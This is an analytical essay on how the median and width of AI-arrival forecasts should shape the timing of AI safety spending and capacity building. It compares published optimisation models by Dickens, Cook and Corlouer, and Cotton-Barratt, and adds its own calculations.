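Raising sigma from 0.8 to 1.5 in a lognormal with a median of ten years increases the hazard at year one from about 0.8% to 8.7%, and the chance of arrival within three years from 7% to 21%. With 8% growth, the hazard passes the growth rate after about eight months instead of four and a half years. The hazard peaks near 9% and falls back below 8% soon after year three, so over the first decade the wide lognormal behaves much like the power law (own calculation).

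Stretching the uniform curve from 20 years to 50 lowers today's hazard from 5% to 2% and, at 8% growth, moves the switch to direct work from year 7.5 to year 37.5 (own calculation). Both planners have become less certain about when AI will arrive, but one should start direct work almost immediately and the other should put it off for decades.

Stretching the uniform curve also moves its median from 10 years to 25, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. Widening a uniform curve that starts today always moves its median, but allowing a later start lets the width change while the median stays fixed. Someone who spreads her probability evenly between year 5 and year 15 has a median of ten years and no hazard today. If she widens the range to run from today to year 20, the median stays the same and today's hazard rises to 5% (own calculation). Widening around a fixed median raised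 the early hazard in both families. The stretched uniform curve had a lower early hazard because its median was later.

The effect of added uncertainty on the best schedule depends on where it puts the probability. Someone who was fairly sure of arrival around 2038 and then adopts Ord's distribution, which has the same median, must move some probability into the next few years, which is a reason to do more direct work now. Someone who moves from Kokotajlo's March distribution to Ord's also adopts a broader curve, but it has a lower hazard for the next few years, so she has more reason to build.

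Some timeline distributions may be wide because research progress can depend on a few large ideas. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, as a sequence of ideas that arrive at random. With the paper's illustrative settings, smooth progress would reach the explosion after 16.65 months. The dates cluster tightly around that figure if progress consists of many small ideas, but if it consists of a few large ones, the distribution is wide with a long right tail, and the chance of an explosion within a year is 14–20%.

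The paper presents these numbers as illustrations of its theorems, not as forecasts, and the extra early probability depends partly on how the model is calibrated. Still, the paper can help a planner choose sigma. If she thinks one or two insights could be decisive, she should use a wider curve than if she expects steady gains from thousands of small improvements.

### Why the lognormal starts at zero

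A lognormal curve gives arrival a density of zero today, whatever its median and sigma. With a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.8, the chance of arrival in the first year is 0.2%, compared with 6.7% for an exponential curve with the same median (own calculation). The lognormal therefore suits a forecaster who thinks arrival within a year is almost impossible. A forecaster who chose it for its long tail may not have considered that it also implies such a low chance of arrival in the next year.

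In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) fitted lognormals to their users' timelines before calculating how fast funders should spend. In their second model, funders hold a stock of people, skills and trust and choose when to use it up. Cook and Corlouer concede that this model's results are fairly sensitive to the chance of AGI in the next few years, which a lognormal keeps small because it starts at zero. They write that a curve with more weight on those years would inevitably call for more spending at the beginning, but probably a similar schedule later on.

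The model's lognormal curve with a 2030 median gives a 21% chance of AGI within three years of 2022, and an exponential curve with the same median gives 23%. The figures are 5% and 11% for a 2040 median, and 1% and 7% for a 2050 median (own calculation). The fact that the lognormal's density starts at zero therefore has little effect on the advice for short timelines and a large effect on the advice for long timelines, where the recommended early spending was already lowest.

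Much of the trouble comes from measuring the lognormal from today, which treats the wait for AI as if it had just begun, although people have been working on AI for seventy years. Suppose the planner instead measures it from ten years ago, keeps sigma at 0.8 and sets the median so that, given no arrival so far, it is still ten years from today. The hazard today is then 6.8% instead of zero, and the chance of arrival within three years is 19% instead of 7%. At 8% growth she should now keep building for as long as growth lasts, because her hazard never gets above about 7%. At 6% she should do direct work at once (own calculation). Both recommendations match those for an exponential, although her curve is still a lognormal with the same sigma and median.

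In his report, Davidson tried versions of his model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence before they reach AGI. The chance of success in the next year was very low at first, rose to a peak and then slowly declined, much like the hazard of a lognormal. After a few decades, though, the results were within a factor of two of his simpler model, because the number of remaining steps is unknown and might be only one. Assuming a hazard that starts near zero therefore requires evidence that several slow steps remain, not just uncertainty about how many there are.

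In 2021, Davidson listed overly high near-term probabilities as a weakness of his framework, because the best AI systems of the time were not nearly as capable as AGI. That argument is much weaker now. Several of the 2026 forecasts put the hazard for the next few years at 10% or more, and even Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### Fitting a curve to two points

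A planner who uses a lognormal must choose its median and sigma. Planners usually take two points from a forecast, such as the dates by which arrival is 25% and 50% likely, and find the one lognormal that passes through both. If the forecast gives three points, the planner has to choose which two to use.

Cook and Corlouer give the example of the Metaculus community's 6 October 2022 forecast for AGI, which put a 25% chance on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. They note that each of the three possible pairs of these points gives a different distribution. The table compares the three distributions over the period that matters most for the schedule (own calculation, counting whole years from 2022).

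| Points used for the fit | Median | Sigma | Arrival within 3 years | Hazard at year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 and 2040 | 2040 | 1.20 | 7% | 1.9% |
| 2040 and 2072 | 2040 | 1.51 | 12% | 4.4% |
| 2030 and 2072 | 2042 | 1.36 | 8% | not calculated |

Fitting a lognormal to the late quartile, 2072, makes the curve wider, which also puts more probability on the next few years. The forecasters who thought AGI might take half a century did not mean to say anything about 2025. But for a planner whose resources grow at 4% a year, using the 2072 figure instead of the 2030 one moves the switch to direct work from just over three years away to about nine months away (own calculation).

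Cook and Corlouer's inputs have a similar inconsistency. Both models include a case with a 2030 median. In the main model, they paired it with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which gives an 8% chance within three years. In the second model, they paired it with a 75% chance by 2040, which gives 21% (own calculation). Comparing the two models' results for this case therefore also means comparing quite different beliefs about the near term.

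Expert surveys have the same problem. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the large surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Each respondent had given three points for each milestone, and the original analysts fitted a gamma distribution, another skewed curve with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can match any two of the points but generally not all three, and the respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers.

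Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were very bad. One respondent had put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. In the worst cases, the curve matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points. This made little difference to the survey's overall results, since errors in individual fits largely disappear when thousands of responses are combined. A planner who works from only her own three numbers doesn't benefit from this, and a fit that misses her 10% point is wrong about the part of the forecast she most needs.

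Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked, which a more flexible curve would not fix. In 2023, half of the respondents on the automation of all tasks were given probabilities and named the matching years. Their median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median answers were 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40. A lognormal through the first pair gives a 4% chance within three years, and one through the second pair gives less than 1% (own calculation). Both pairs give the same sigma, so this difference comes entirely from the median.

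Ord's median and 80% interval imply a 10% chance of arrival within about 3 years, 50% within about 12 and 90% within about 100. His distribution is more skewed than the lognormal family allows, so no lognormal passes through all three points and a planner has to choose between fits. A lognormal through the first two points has a sigma of 1.08 and gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years. A lognormal through the last two has a sigma of 1.65 and gives 30%, but it doubles Ord's chance of arrival within three years from 10% to 20% (own calculation).

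The first curve matches Ord's separate estimate of about 1 in 5 for the next five years and the second does not, so somebody who shares his views should use the first to decide what to do this year. But the first curve underestimates the chance he gives to a very long wait. It puts the chance that the wait exceeds a century at only 2.5% (own calculation), while Ord puts it at 10%. For decisions that depend on those late dates, they need a different curve or a mixture of two.

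## Moving the median: what two optimisation models found

People who compare timelines usually compare medians, so a planner may want to know how much a later median should slow her spending. Two published models estimate this. Michael Dickens built the first in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer built a much more detailed one in 2022. In both, a single funder controls all AI safety funding and looks for the spending plan with the best expected outcome.

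### Spending decided once a decade

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens models a funder with a fixed amount of capital. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If enough safety research exists by then, humanity survives. Otherwise, everyone dies. The amount of research required is also unknown, so Dickens gives both it and the arrival date lognormal distributions.

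Once a decade, the funder decides what share of her capital to spend on research. The rest earns an investment return. If humanity survives, the value of her remaining money is the logarithm of its amount, so every doubling adds the same value. A program searches for the spending shares over two centuries that give the highest expected value.

| Median time to AGI | Best spending plan |
|---|---|
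| 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years (2050) | Rises to a peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Later medians therefore mean slower and later spending. In general, the funder should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to come within the decade, spend most heavily from a few decades before the median, and cut back if the median passes without AGI. This schedule follows the lognormal's hazard, which rises and then falls. With a median of 100 years and a sigma of 0.8, the hazard never exceeds about 1% a year (own calculation), so the funder loses little by leaving her money invested for decades.

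Dickens calls this a toy model. He chose ten-year steps because his software could not handle a separate decision for every year. The steps are a serious limitation for short timelines, since a funder with a ten-year median has an even chance of making only one decision before AGI arrives. Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale.

The low spending rates depend heavily on how much value Dickens assigns to leftover money. In an earlier draft he assigned it none, so the funder's only goal was to minimise the risk of extinction, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade. If investment returns were low and timelines short, the funder spent a little at first and then everything at once, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before it.

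A commenter thought the earlier version, which placed no value on leftover money, suited an altruist better, because a safe AGI would make the future so valuable that the funder's remaining money would hardly matter. Suppose the funder expects to have 22,000 units of money left, the natural logarithm of which is about 10. Under the new version, doubling that money raises the value of survival by about 7%, so she would accept a fall in the chance of survival from 50% to 47% to get it (own calculation). Few people who fund safety work would make that trade. Dickens replied that he had added the leftover value because it made his conclusion harder to dismiss, since short timelines call for faster spending even when the funder has something else to spend on. He did not claim that the new version was more realistic.

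### The same model with people in place of money

Another commenter asked what the model implied for labour, which seemed scarcer than money. Dickens answered by replacing investment with capacity building in the model. He assumed the field had about 1% of the labour it would need, capacity building increased labour by 20% a year, and the median was 2050. The best plan was to do only capacity building until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into direct research.

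This is less surprising given how fast labour grows at 20% a year. It goes from 1% of the required amount to 6% after ten years, 38% after twenty and 237% after thirty (own calculation). After twenty years, the field would probably have too few people to finish even if they all switched to research, but after thirty it could spare some of them.

In this version, a person who does research for a decade is no longer available afterwards, which is clearly wrong. Dickens tried a second version in which 3% of researchers retire or quit each year and the rest stay in the field. The best plan was still to build capacity for three decades. Direct research then took about 30% of labour each decade until 2080, after which almost everybody returned to capacity building. He was not sure he had modelled the change correctly.

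The plan also depends on the field growing 237-fold in thirty years without slowing down. If growth stopped after fifteen years, waiting until 2050 would gain nothing. A planner who uses these results should therefore spend at least as much time estimating the field's growth rate as estimating her median.

### Cook and Corlouer's equations

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder can change her spending continuously and divide it between research and influence. Research is everything that would help make AGI safe if she had full control over it, including technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the control she actually has over how AI companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

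Let M be her money, R her stock of research and I her stock of influence, and let x and y be her yearly spending on research and influence. With their best guesses filled in and a prime marking the yearly rate of change, the three stocks follow these equations:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The powers 0.3 and 0.2 on x and y mean that returns diminish strongly. If the funder doubles her research spending in a year, she gets only 23% more new research, and doubling her spending on influence brings only 15% more.

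Research loses 3% of its value a year because some of it goes out of date. Influence loses 25% a year, so half of it is gone in under three years. The term I^0.3 means that influence is easier to gain for someone who already has some. The factor c(t) falls over time as other groups compete to influence the same companies. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

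Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. With Z for preparedness and b for the weight on research,

Z = [b × R^0.3 + (1 − b) × I^0.3]^(1/0.3).

The power 0.3 makes the two partial substitutes, so a lot of research can make up for some missing influence but not easily for all of it. If AGI arrives when preparedness is Z, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + exp(−k(Z − Z₀))).

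The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness, Z, increases. The curve is flat when preparedness is low, steepest at Z₀ (where the chance of success is 50%), and flat again near certainty. The constant k sets how steep it is. Where the chance of success is 4%, an extra unit of preparedness adds less than a sixth of what it adds at 50% (own calculation).

The funder doesn't know the arrival date, so she weights the chance of success at each date by the density p(t). She maximises

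U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−0.02t) dt.

The last factor is a 2% discount rate for other disasters that could make her work useless. Unlike Dickens's final version, U gives no value to money left when AGI arrives.

### How they solve for the schedule

The funder has to choose two whole curves, x(t) and y(t), and each choice affects everything after it. Cook and Corlouer use optimal control, a branch of mathematics for problems of this kind. It calculates how much U would gain from one more unit of each stock at each date. Under the best schedule, the last dollar has the same value whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it.

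The research side shows how this relates to the hazard rule (own calculation). A dollar saved today becomes exp(rt) dollars by year t if r is constant, so the price of money must fall at the rate r. The last dollar of research spending buys 0.3 × x^(−0.7) units of research, each worth its price v(t). Setting the two values equal gives

x(t) = x(0) × [exp(rt) × v(t)/v(0)]^(1/0.7).

If research never goes out of date and every unit adds equally to the chance of success, v(t) is proportional to the survival probability S(t). The bracketed term then equals V(t), the value of waiting, and the formula becomes the retiree's spending formula with γ = 0.7. In the full model, timelines still affect research spending through v(t), but v(t) also depends on the decay of old research and the S-shaped curve. A unit of research is valuable when it is likely to be in use at arrival and when preparedness is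 on the steep part of the curve.

No formula solves the whole system, so Cook and Corlouer solve it numerically. They require that, at the end of the plan, the funder has no money left and further research is worth nothing. The software searches for curves that meet both these end conditions and the starting conditions. They warn that it sometimes finds a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

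### Spending by median and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three medians and three levels of difficulty. The chance of success if AGI arrived immediately was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard. The S-shaped curve was flatter in the harder cases. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year.

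| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Small differences between these rates mean little. Cook and Corlouer read them off charts, and they give the rate for the hard case with a 2050 median as about 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. But a later median clearly lowers the best spending rate at every difficulty, with most of the drop between 2030 and 2040. Even the lowest rates are above 3% a year, their upper estimate of what the AI safety community was spending at the time.

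With a 2030 median, a funder who thinks safety is hard should spend faster than one who thinks it is easy, but with a 2040 or 2050 median she should spend more slowly. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A pessimistic funder starts on the flat part, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. If she has decades, she can save until she can afford to reach the steep part, but if she has only eight years, saving gains her little and she does better to spend straight away. Cook and Corlouer saw a similar effect when they changed the budget. A funder with a tenth of the money saved more at first, and one with ten times the money spent at a much higher rate.

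Judging by the gains in brackets, the schedule seems to matter most to people with short timelines. A funder with a 2030 median and medium difficulty loses a lot by spending only 4% a year. A funder with a 2050 median who thinks safety is hard loses almost nothing by doing the same, so she has little reason to calculate an exact schedule.

In both models, an earlier median raises spending, but Cook and Corlouer's rates are much higher than Dickens's. For a median near 2050, the funder in Cook and Corlouer's medium case spends about 10% a year, while Dickens's funder spends 3% at its peak. Cook and Corlouer's rate rises to 30% for a median eight years away, and Dickens's peak rises to 5% for a median ten years away. The value of leftover money probably explains much of the gap, because only Dickens's funder has a reason to keep some for after AGI.

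### Doubts about the spending rates

Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in this model, even though, under the hazard rule, a funder whose money grows more slowly has less reason to wait. She will also have less money in ten years than a funder with fast growth, so she can't spend as large a share today without running short later. With Cook and Corlouer's inputs, this second effect seems to outweigh the first.

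The equations' assumption that more spending always produces more research, even if only a little more, is harder to accept. One commenter suspected that a real funder who raised spending to these rates would have to fund projects that do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for wasting money. There may also be a limited number of worthwhile projects in a given year. Either problem would cap the spending rate, however short the timelines are.

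An early reviewer thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole safety budget. A donor who controls a small part of it faces a different problem, because other donors may respond to what she does, and the reviewer's own models of that situation had led him to different conclusions. He also found errors he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. Cook had not yet worked through all of them when he replied.

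One of these errors concerns what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend money on last-minute work. Their main results assume no warning. When they added one, U rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of her money over six months, and by 56% if she could spend 20% over a year. The best spending rate before the warning also rose, which they had not expected, because a warning seems like a reason to keep money in reserve.

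The model raises research spending to the power 0.05 during the warning and 0.3 before it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. At $100 million a year, spending during the warning is 32% as productive as spending before it if the unit is a million dollars, but only 1% as productive if the unit is one dollar (own calculation). The 36% and 56% gains are therefore weak evidence about the value of a warning. The model still gives a reason to plan for one, because unspent money is useful only if the funder has something to spend it on when the warning comes.

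The model also includes a rough test of Ord's argument about serial depth. Cook and Corlouer changed the research equation so that each piece of research made the next one more expensive, as it might if progress depended on a few hard problems. The best spending rate went up, which they could not explain. It also went up when they made each piece of research cheaper than the last. Neither version includes a minimum time for research to pass through its stages, which was central to Ord's argument, so the test does little to support or weaken it.

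### What happens when the inputs are uncertain

The notebook that runs the model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook guessed their values himself and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. In November 2022, a month after the original publication, he added a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. He then looked for simple spending rules that did well on average.

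If the funder has to spend the same share of her capital every year, the best rate is 4–6%. If she can change the rate once, in 2030, she should spend about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards. These rates are well below the 12% that Cook and Corlouer found for the medium case with a 2040 median. This may be partly because Cook allowed for a warning in these runs, and he thought the rates would probably have been higher without one. A fixed rate must also work for the whole century, so it can't be very high in the first decade. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

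The simulation weakens the case for very fast spending. Spending a constant 4% a year did badly in the grid for a 2030 median, but it is within the range that did best once nearly all the inputs were uncertain. Both results are above the community's rate of at most 3%, so they support some increase. But a funder should spend 30% a year only if she is confident in a short median and in most of Cook's other guesses.

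### The grid changes the width as well as the median

The drop from 30% to 12% can't be attributed entirely to the later median, because the 2030 and 2040 curves also have different widths. Cook and Corlouer fitted the 2030 curve to its median and an earlier date, 2027. They fitted the other two to their medians and a later date, with a 75% chance by 2060 for the 2040 curve and by 2075 for the 2050 curve. The resulting sigmas are about 0.7, 1.1 and 0.95 (own calculation).

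The table shows how much this matters for the retirement model's planner with γ = 1, whose first-year share is 1 divided by the expected length of her plan. It gives that share for each of the three curves, assuming no discount rate and a plan that ends by 2100 (own calculation).

| Median | Sigma | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival after 2060 | First-year share | First-year share if sigma were 1 |
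|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.70 | 8% | 1% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| 2040 | 1.11 | 5% | 25% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 2050 | 0.95 | 1% | 37% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Moving the median from 2030 to 2040 cuts the planner's share by 62% with the published widths and by half with equal widths. The narrow 2030 curve leaves almost no chance of a long wait, so the planner has few later years to save for and can spend more now.

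Her shares are only about a third of those in the grid's medium row, but they fall in nearly the same proportions from one median to the next. The difference in width therefore probably exaggerates the median's effect in the grid too, but measuring by how much would require rerunning the full model with equal widths.

A newer and simpler model by Dickens helps separate the two effects. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, posted in May 2026, he asks how quickly to give away the money he made at a start-up. Early gifts can have compounding effects and later gifts benefit from better information, so if he knew the arrival date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Since he doesn't know it, he averages the plans for all the possible dates. If arrival is equally likely in five years or ten, he gives away half the money at 20% a year and the other half at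 10% a year. Together, that comes to 15% of the total a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five.

Dickens found that, with a median timeline of seven years, he should give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. He got similar results from a lognormal and a Pareto distribution, although the Pareto, which has a thicker tail, moved more of the giving to the start.

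The table below compares his rule with that of the γ = 1 planner for different lognormal curves (own calculation).

| Median | Sigma | First-year share, Dickens's rule | First-year share, planner with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.4 | 15% | 13% |
| 7 years | 0.8 | 19% | 10% |
| 7 years | 1.2 | 25% | 7% |
| 14 years | 0.8 | 10% | 5% |

Doubling the median roughly halves the first-year share under both rules. Widening the curve raises the share under Dickens's rule but lowers it for the planner. Dickens's rule responds strongly to the extra chance of a very early arrival, because money assigned to an early date must be spent quickly. The planner also accounts for the extra years in which she might still need money.

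The planner's rule is better justified because it maximises a stated goal, whereas averaging the best plans for known dates doesn't necessarily give the best plan for an unknown date. In the example with five or ten years, she would spend 13.3% a year at first and then 6.7%, a little more evenly than Dickens. But her rule depends on γ = 1, and under constant returns a wider distribution with the same median can make the switch to direct work come earlier. So a planner can be fairly confident that a later median means slower spending, but she has to decide how quickly her returns diminish before she can tell how a wider distribution should change her schedule.

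Dickens left investment returns out of his model. He normally assumes 5% a year after inflation, which he thought too small to change the results much. A commenter argued for 50–100% a year, based on the recent performance of hedge funds that bet on AI. With a seven-year median and a sigma of 0.8, the hazard peaks at about 14% a year (own calculation), so at constant returns, earning 50–100% a year would favour leaving the money invested for as long as those rates lasted. Dickens replied that a few very good years are poor evidence of future returns, and that stocks that have done unusually well over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

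### Peak effort after the most likely date

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the choice between direct work and capacity building. The funder has a stock of capacity, K, made up of things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. She can use up some of it at a rate x to produce direct work, C, which helps immediately but soon goes out of date. They call this crunching. Examples are putting safety ideas into practice on current AI systems or asking policymakers for favours. The stocks follow

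K′ = rK − x

C′ = c(t) × x^0.3 − 0.5C.

Capacity grows at 40% a year at first and later at 20%. Direct work loses about 40% of its value each year. The chance of success is again an S-shaped function, but now of C, and the funder maximises the same U.

She should use 5–10% of her capacity a year on crunching if her median is 2030, but no more than about 3% a year if it is 2040 or 2050, though a lognormal starts at zero, which lowers the early figures. In every case, the heaviest crunching begins after the mode.

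A commenter found this very counterintuitive and wondered whether it was absurd enough to discredit the model. The model's three curves are skewed, so their modes come early, in about late 2023, 2027 and 2033, well before their medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. At the mode, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived is still between 83% and 89% (own calculation), so the funder is not planning to make her greatest effort when it is probably too late, although it does sound that way.

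The rule for short-lived work explains why the funder should wait even longer, until the density is falling as fast as her capacity is growing. Cook and Corlouer give essentially the same explanation.

The objection is partly right about the growth rates. The density of the 2030 curve never falls faster than 13.5% a year, and the other two fall more slowly, while capacity always grows by at least 20% a year. With constant returns, a funder following the rule would therefore wait forever (own calculation). The funder in the model starts sooner because the model has strongly diminishing returns, an S-shaped curve and an end date. A planner who doubts that a field can grow by 20% a year for decades should crunch earlier than these schedules suggest. But she should still expect her peak effort on short-lived work to come after the mode, as long as her capacity is still growing at that point.

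Diminishing returns also make it a mistake to save all the effort for the peak. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020), an earlier comparison of several simple models, found that funders should spend part of their budget in every period if work lowers the risk only temporarily.

### Figures that belong to 2022

Cook and Corlouer put the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, based on estimates from 2021 and October 2022. They estimated that at least $4 billion of it was for AI safety. More than half of the total, $17 billion, was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

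Losing that money also undermines the 20% annual growth rate, which came from the community's wealth rising from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without Bankman-Fried's share, it rose to only $15.3 billion, or by about 6% a year (own calculation). In the model, a smaller budget and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, so the October figures were probably too high for the community in December.

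The medians need converting too, because the model depends on the number of years until arrival, not on the calendar date. The 2030, 2040 and 2050 cases stood for waits of 8, 18 and 28 years. In late 2026, the same waits give medians of about 2034, 2044 and 2054. Ord's median of 2038 is about 12 years away and would fall between the first two columns. Kokotajlo's March 2026 median was about four years away, half the shortest wait in the grid, and his forecasts have shortened since. Extending the 30% figure to a wait that short would require running the model again, especially because Cook and Corlouer assume that a funder can turn money into research without delay.

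## Probability in the next few years and the time projects take to pay off

Unlike the research in Cook and Corlouer's model, real projects take time, and a five-year project may achieve nothing if AI arrives in three years. The probability a planner gives to AI arriving in the next few years should therefore affect which projects she chooses, as well as how much effort she puts into preparing for early arrival.

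### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early arrival

In 2015, almost everyone who had considered the question thought AI was much more likely to come late than soon. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) nevertheless argued, from four premises, that early arrival deserved more work than its probability alone would justify.

- If AI arrives early, only the people working today can do anything about it.
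- If it arrives late, today's researchers can still work on the problem later, and so can people who have not yet joined the field.
- The field will probably grow, so late arrival would follow far more total work than early arrival.
- An extra unit of work achieves less when it is added to a larger total.

It follows that an extra unit of work does more good if AI comes early, and this can outweigh the lower probability.

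Cotton-Barratt based the premise about diminishing returns on how little anyone knows about how hard the problem is. Suppose a planner thinks making AI safe could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that every doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total work, r, so an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r.

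He then compared two cases, "soon" and "later", in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years or in the 50 years after that. In each case, the value of extra work is the probability p of the case, multiplied by the relevance n of work done today and divided by r. Relevance allows for nearsightedness, Ord's point that distant dangers are harder to prepare for. The comparison is therefore

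value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon).

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute roughly estimated each factor. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on later arrival.

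That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially and adding 1% to everything done so far makes the total 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the amount of future work no longer matters. What matters is how much work it takes to add 1% today, which depends on the work already done, h:

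value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon/p_later) × (h_later/h_soon).

The median estimate was that work on late arrival had so far received three times as much effort as work on early arrival. This makes the ratio 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. He concluded that both cases deserved attention and, more tentatively, that the field should do more about early arrival. The figures were very uncertain, and in the calculation without growth, combining the lowest answers for every factor gives 0.12, while the highest give 153 (own calculation).

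### How well the premises hold up

The field has grown, as Ord expected. In his essay for Forethought, he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, a term Ord did not know. AI governance now has hundreds of practitioners. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which AI arrival dates offer the most opportunity to do good, puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year.

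Cotton-Barratt chose 20 years as the dividing line somewhat arbitrarily and invited readers to move it, so the same argument can be applied to a current forecast. Ord's distribution gives a 20% chance of arrival in the next five years and a 30% chance between then and 2038. The midpoints of these periods are about six years apart. In that time, a field that has long grown at 10–25% a year will raise its total work to 1.8 to 3.8 times the earlier amount. A unit of work aimed at the next five years is therefore worth 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as one aimed at the later period, even though arrival is more likely in the later period (own calculation, leaving out nearsightedness).

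The premise about diminishing returns is less secure. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With his median estimates, work aimed at early arrival is worth more only if a tenfold increase in total work cuts the value of an extra unit by more than a factor of three (own calculation). Under Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, an extra unit can even be worth less when little work has been done, because the curve starts out flat. Which curve to use depends on what the planner knows about the difficulty of the problem. If she thinks the work required could be almost any amount, the logarithm is reasonable. If she has a fairly good idea of the amount, and the field could not reach it within five years, she should aim at later dates.

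Some work on late arrival also can't wait. If AI arrives in 2036, a programme that takes ten years to pay off has to start in 2026, and people who join the field in 2030 will be too late to start it. Forethought's examples of such slow work include outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices who may later reach senior ones, and the development of an AI safety community in China. Because only people in the field today can do certain work, they have reason to start some slow projects now as well as to prepare for early arrival.

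Cotton-Barratt's models also treat work on early arrival and work on late arrival as separate. But Forethought points out that research done for early arrival builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later. Preparing for early arrival therefore takes less away from preparing for late arrival than the models imply.

### Comparing a fast project with a slow one

A project's *payoff time* is the time from its start to its first useful effect. Suppose a planner can fund either a research project that produces results after one year or a training programme whose graduates start useful work after five. If both stay useful from then on, the research keeps a share S(1) of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive late, and the programme keeps a share S(5). The programme is the better choice if its value with late AI would be more than S(1)/S(5) times that of the research.

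The choice between the projects depends on the probability that AI arrives in years two to five, because earlier arrival ruins both projects and later arrival ruins neither. Let S(t) be the probability that AI has not arrived by the end of year t. If q is the chance that AI arrives in years two to five, given that it has not arrived in the first, then S(1)/S(5) = 1/(1 − q).

On Ord's distribution, S(1) is about 97% and S(5) is 80%, so the training programme must be worth about 1.2 times as much as the research. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, S(1) is 90% and S(5) is about 50%, so it must be worth about 1.8 times as much (own calculation, with a constant hazard between the published dates). If we take Kokotajlo's median to be exactly four years away, his S(5) is nearer 45% and the ratio rises to 2. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since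 AI 2027* gives his January 2026 median for AI that matches top experts as December 2030, almost five years away, so a five-year project started that January would also have kept about half its value.

The hazard rule implies that waiting the extra four years is worthwhile if the result grows by more than about 5% a year under Ord's distribution, or 15% under Kokotajlo's (my calculation).

Shorter timelines can weaken the case for the faster project. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance to AI arriving within a year and 10% to the four years after that. To prefer the training programme, she needs it to be worth more than 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as much as the research. A planner who gives 2% to the first year and 40% to the next four needs it to be worth more than 0.98/0.58 ≈ 1.7 times as much. The first planner expects AI much sooner but has less reason to choose the research, because arrival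 within the first year would ruin both projects (own calculation).

The comparison changes if each project's results are useful for only two years. The research then helps if AI arrives in years one to three, and the programme helps if it arrives in years five to seven. The programme needs to be worth 1.4 times as much as the research on Kokotajlo's distribution, but only two-thirds as much on Ord's, because Ord thinks AI is more likely to arrive in the later period (own calculation).

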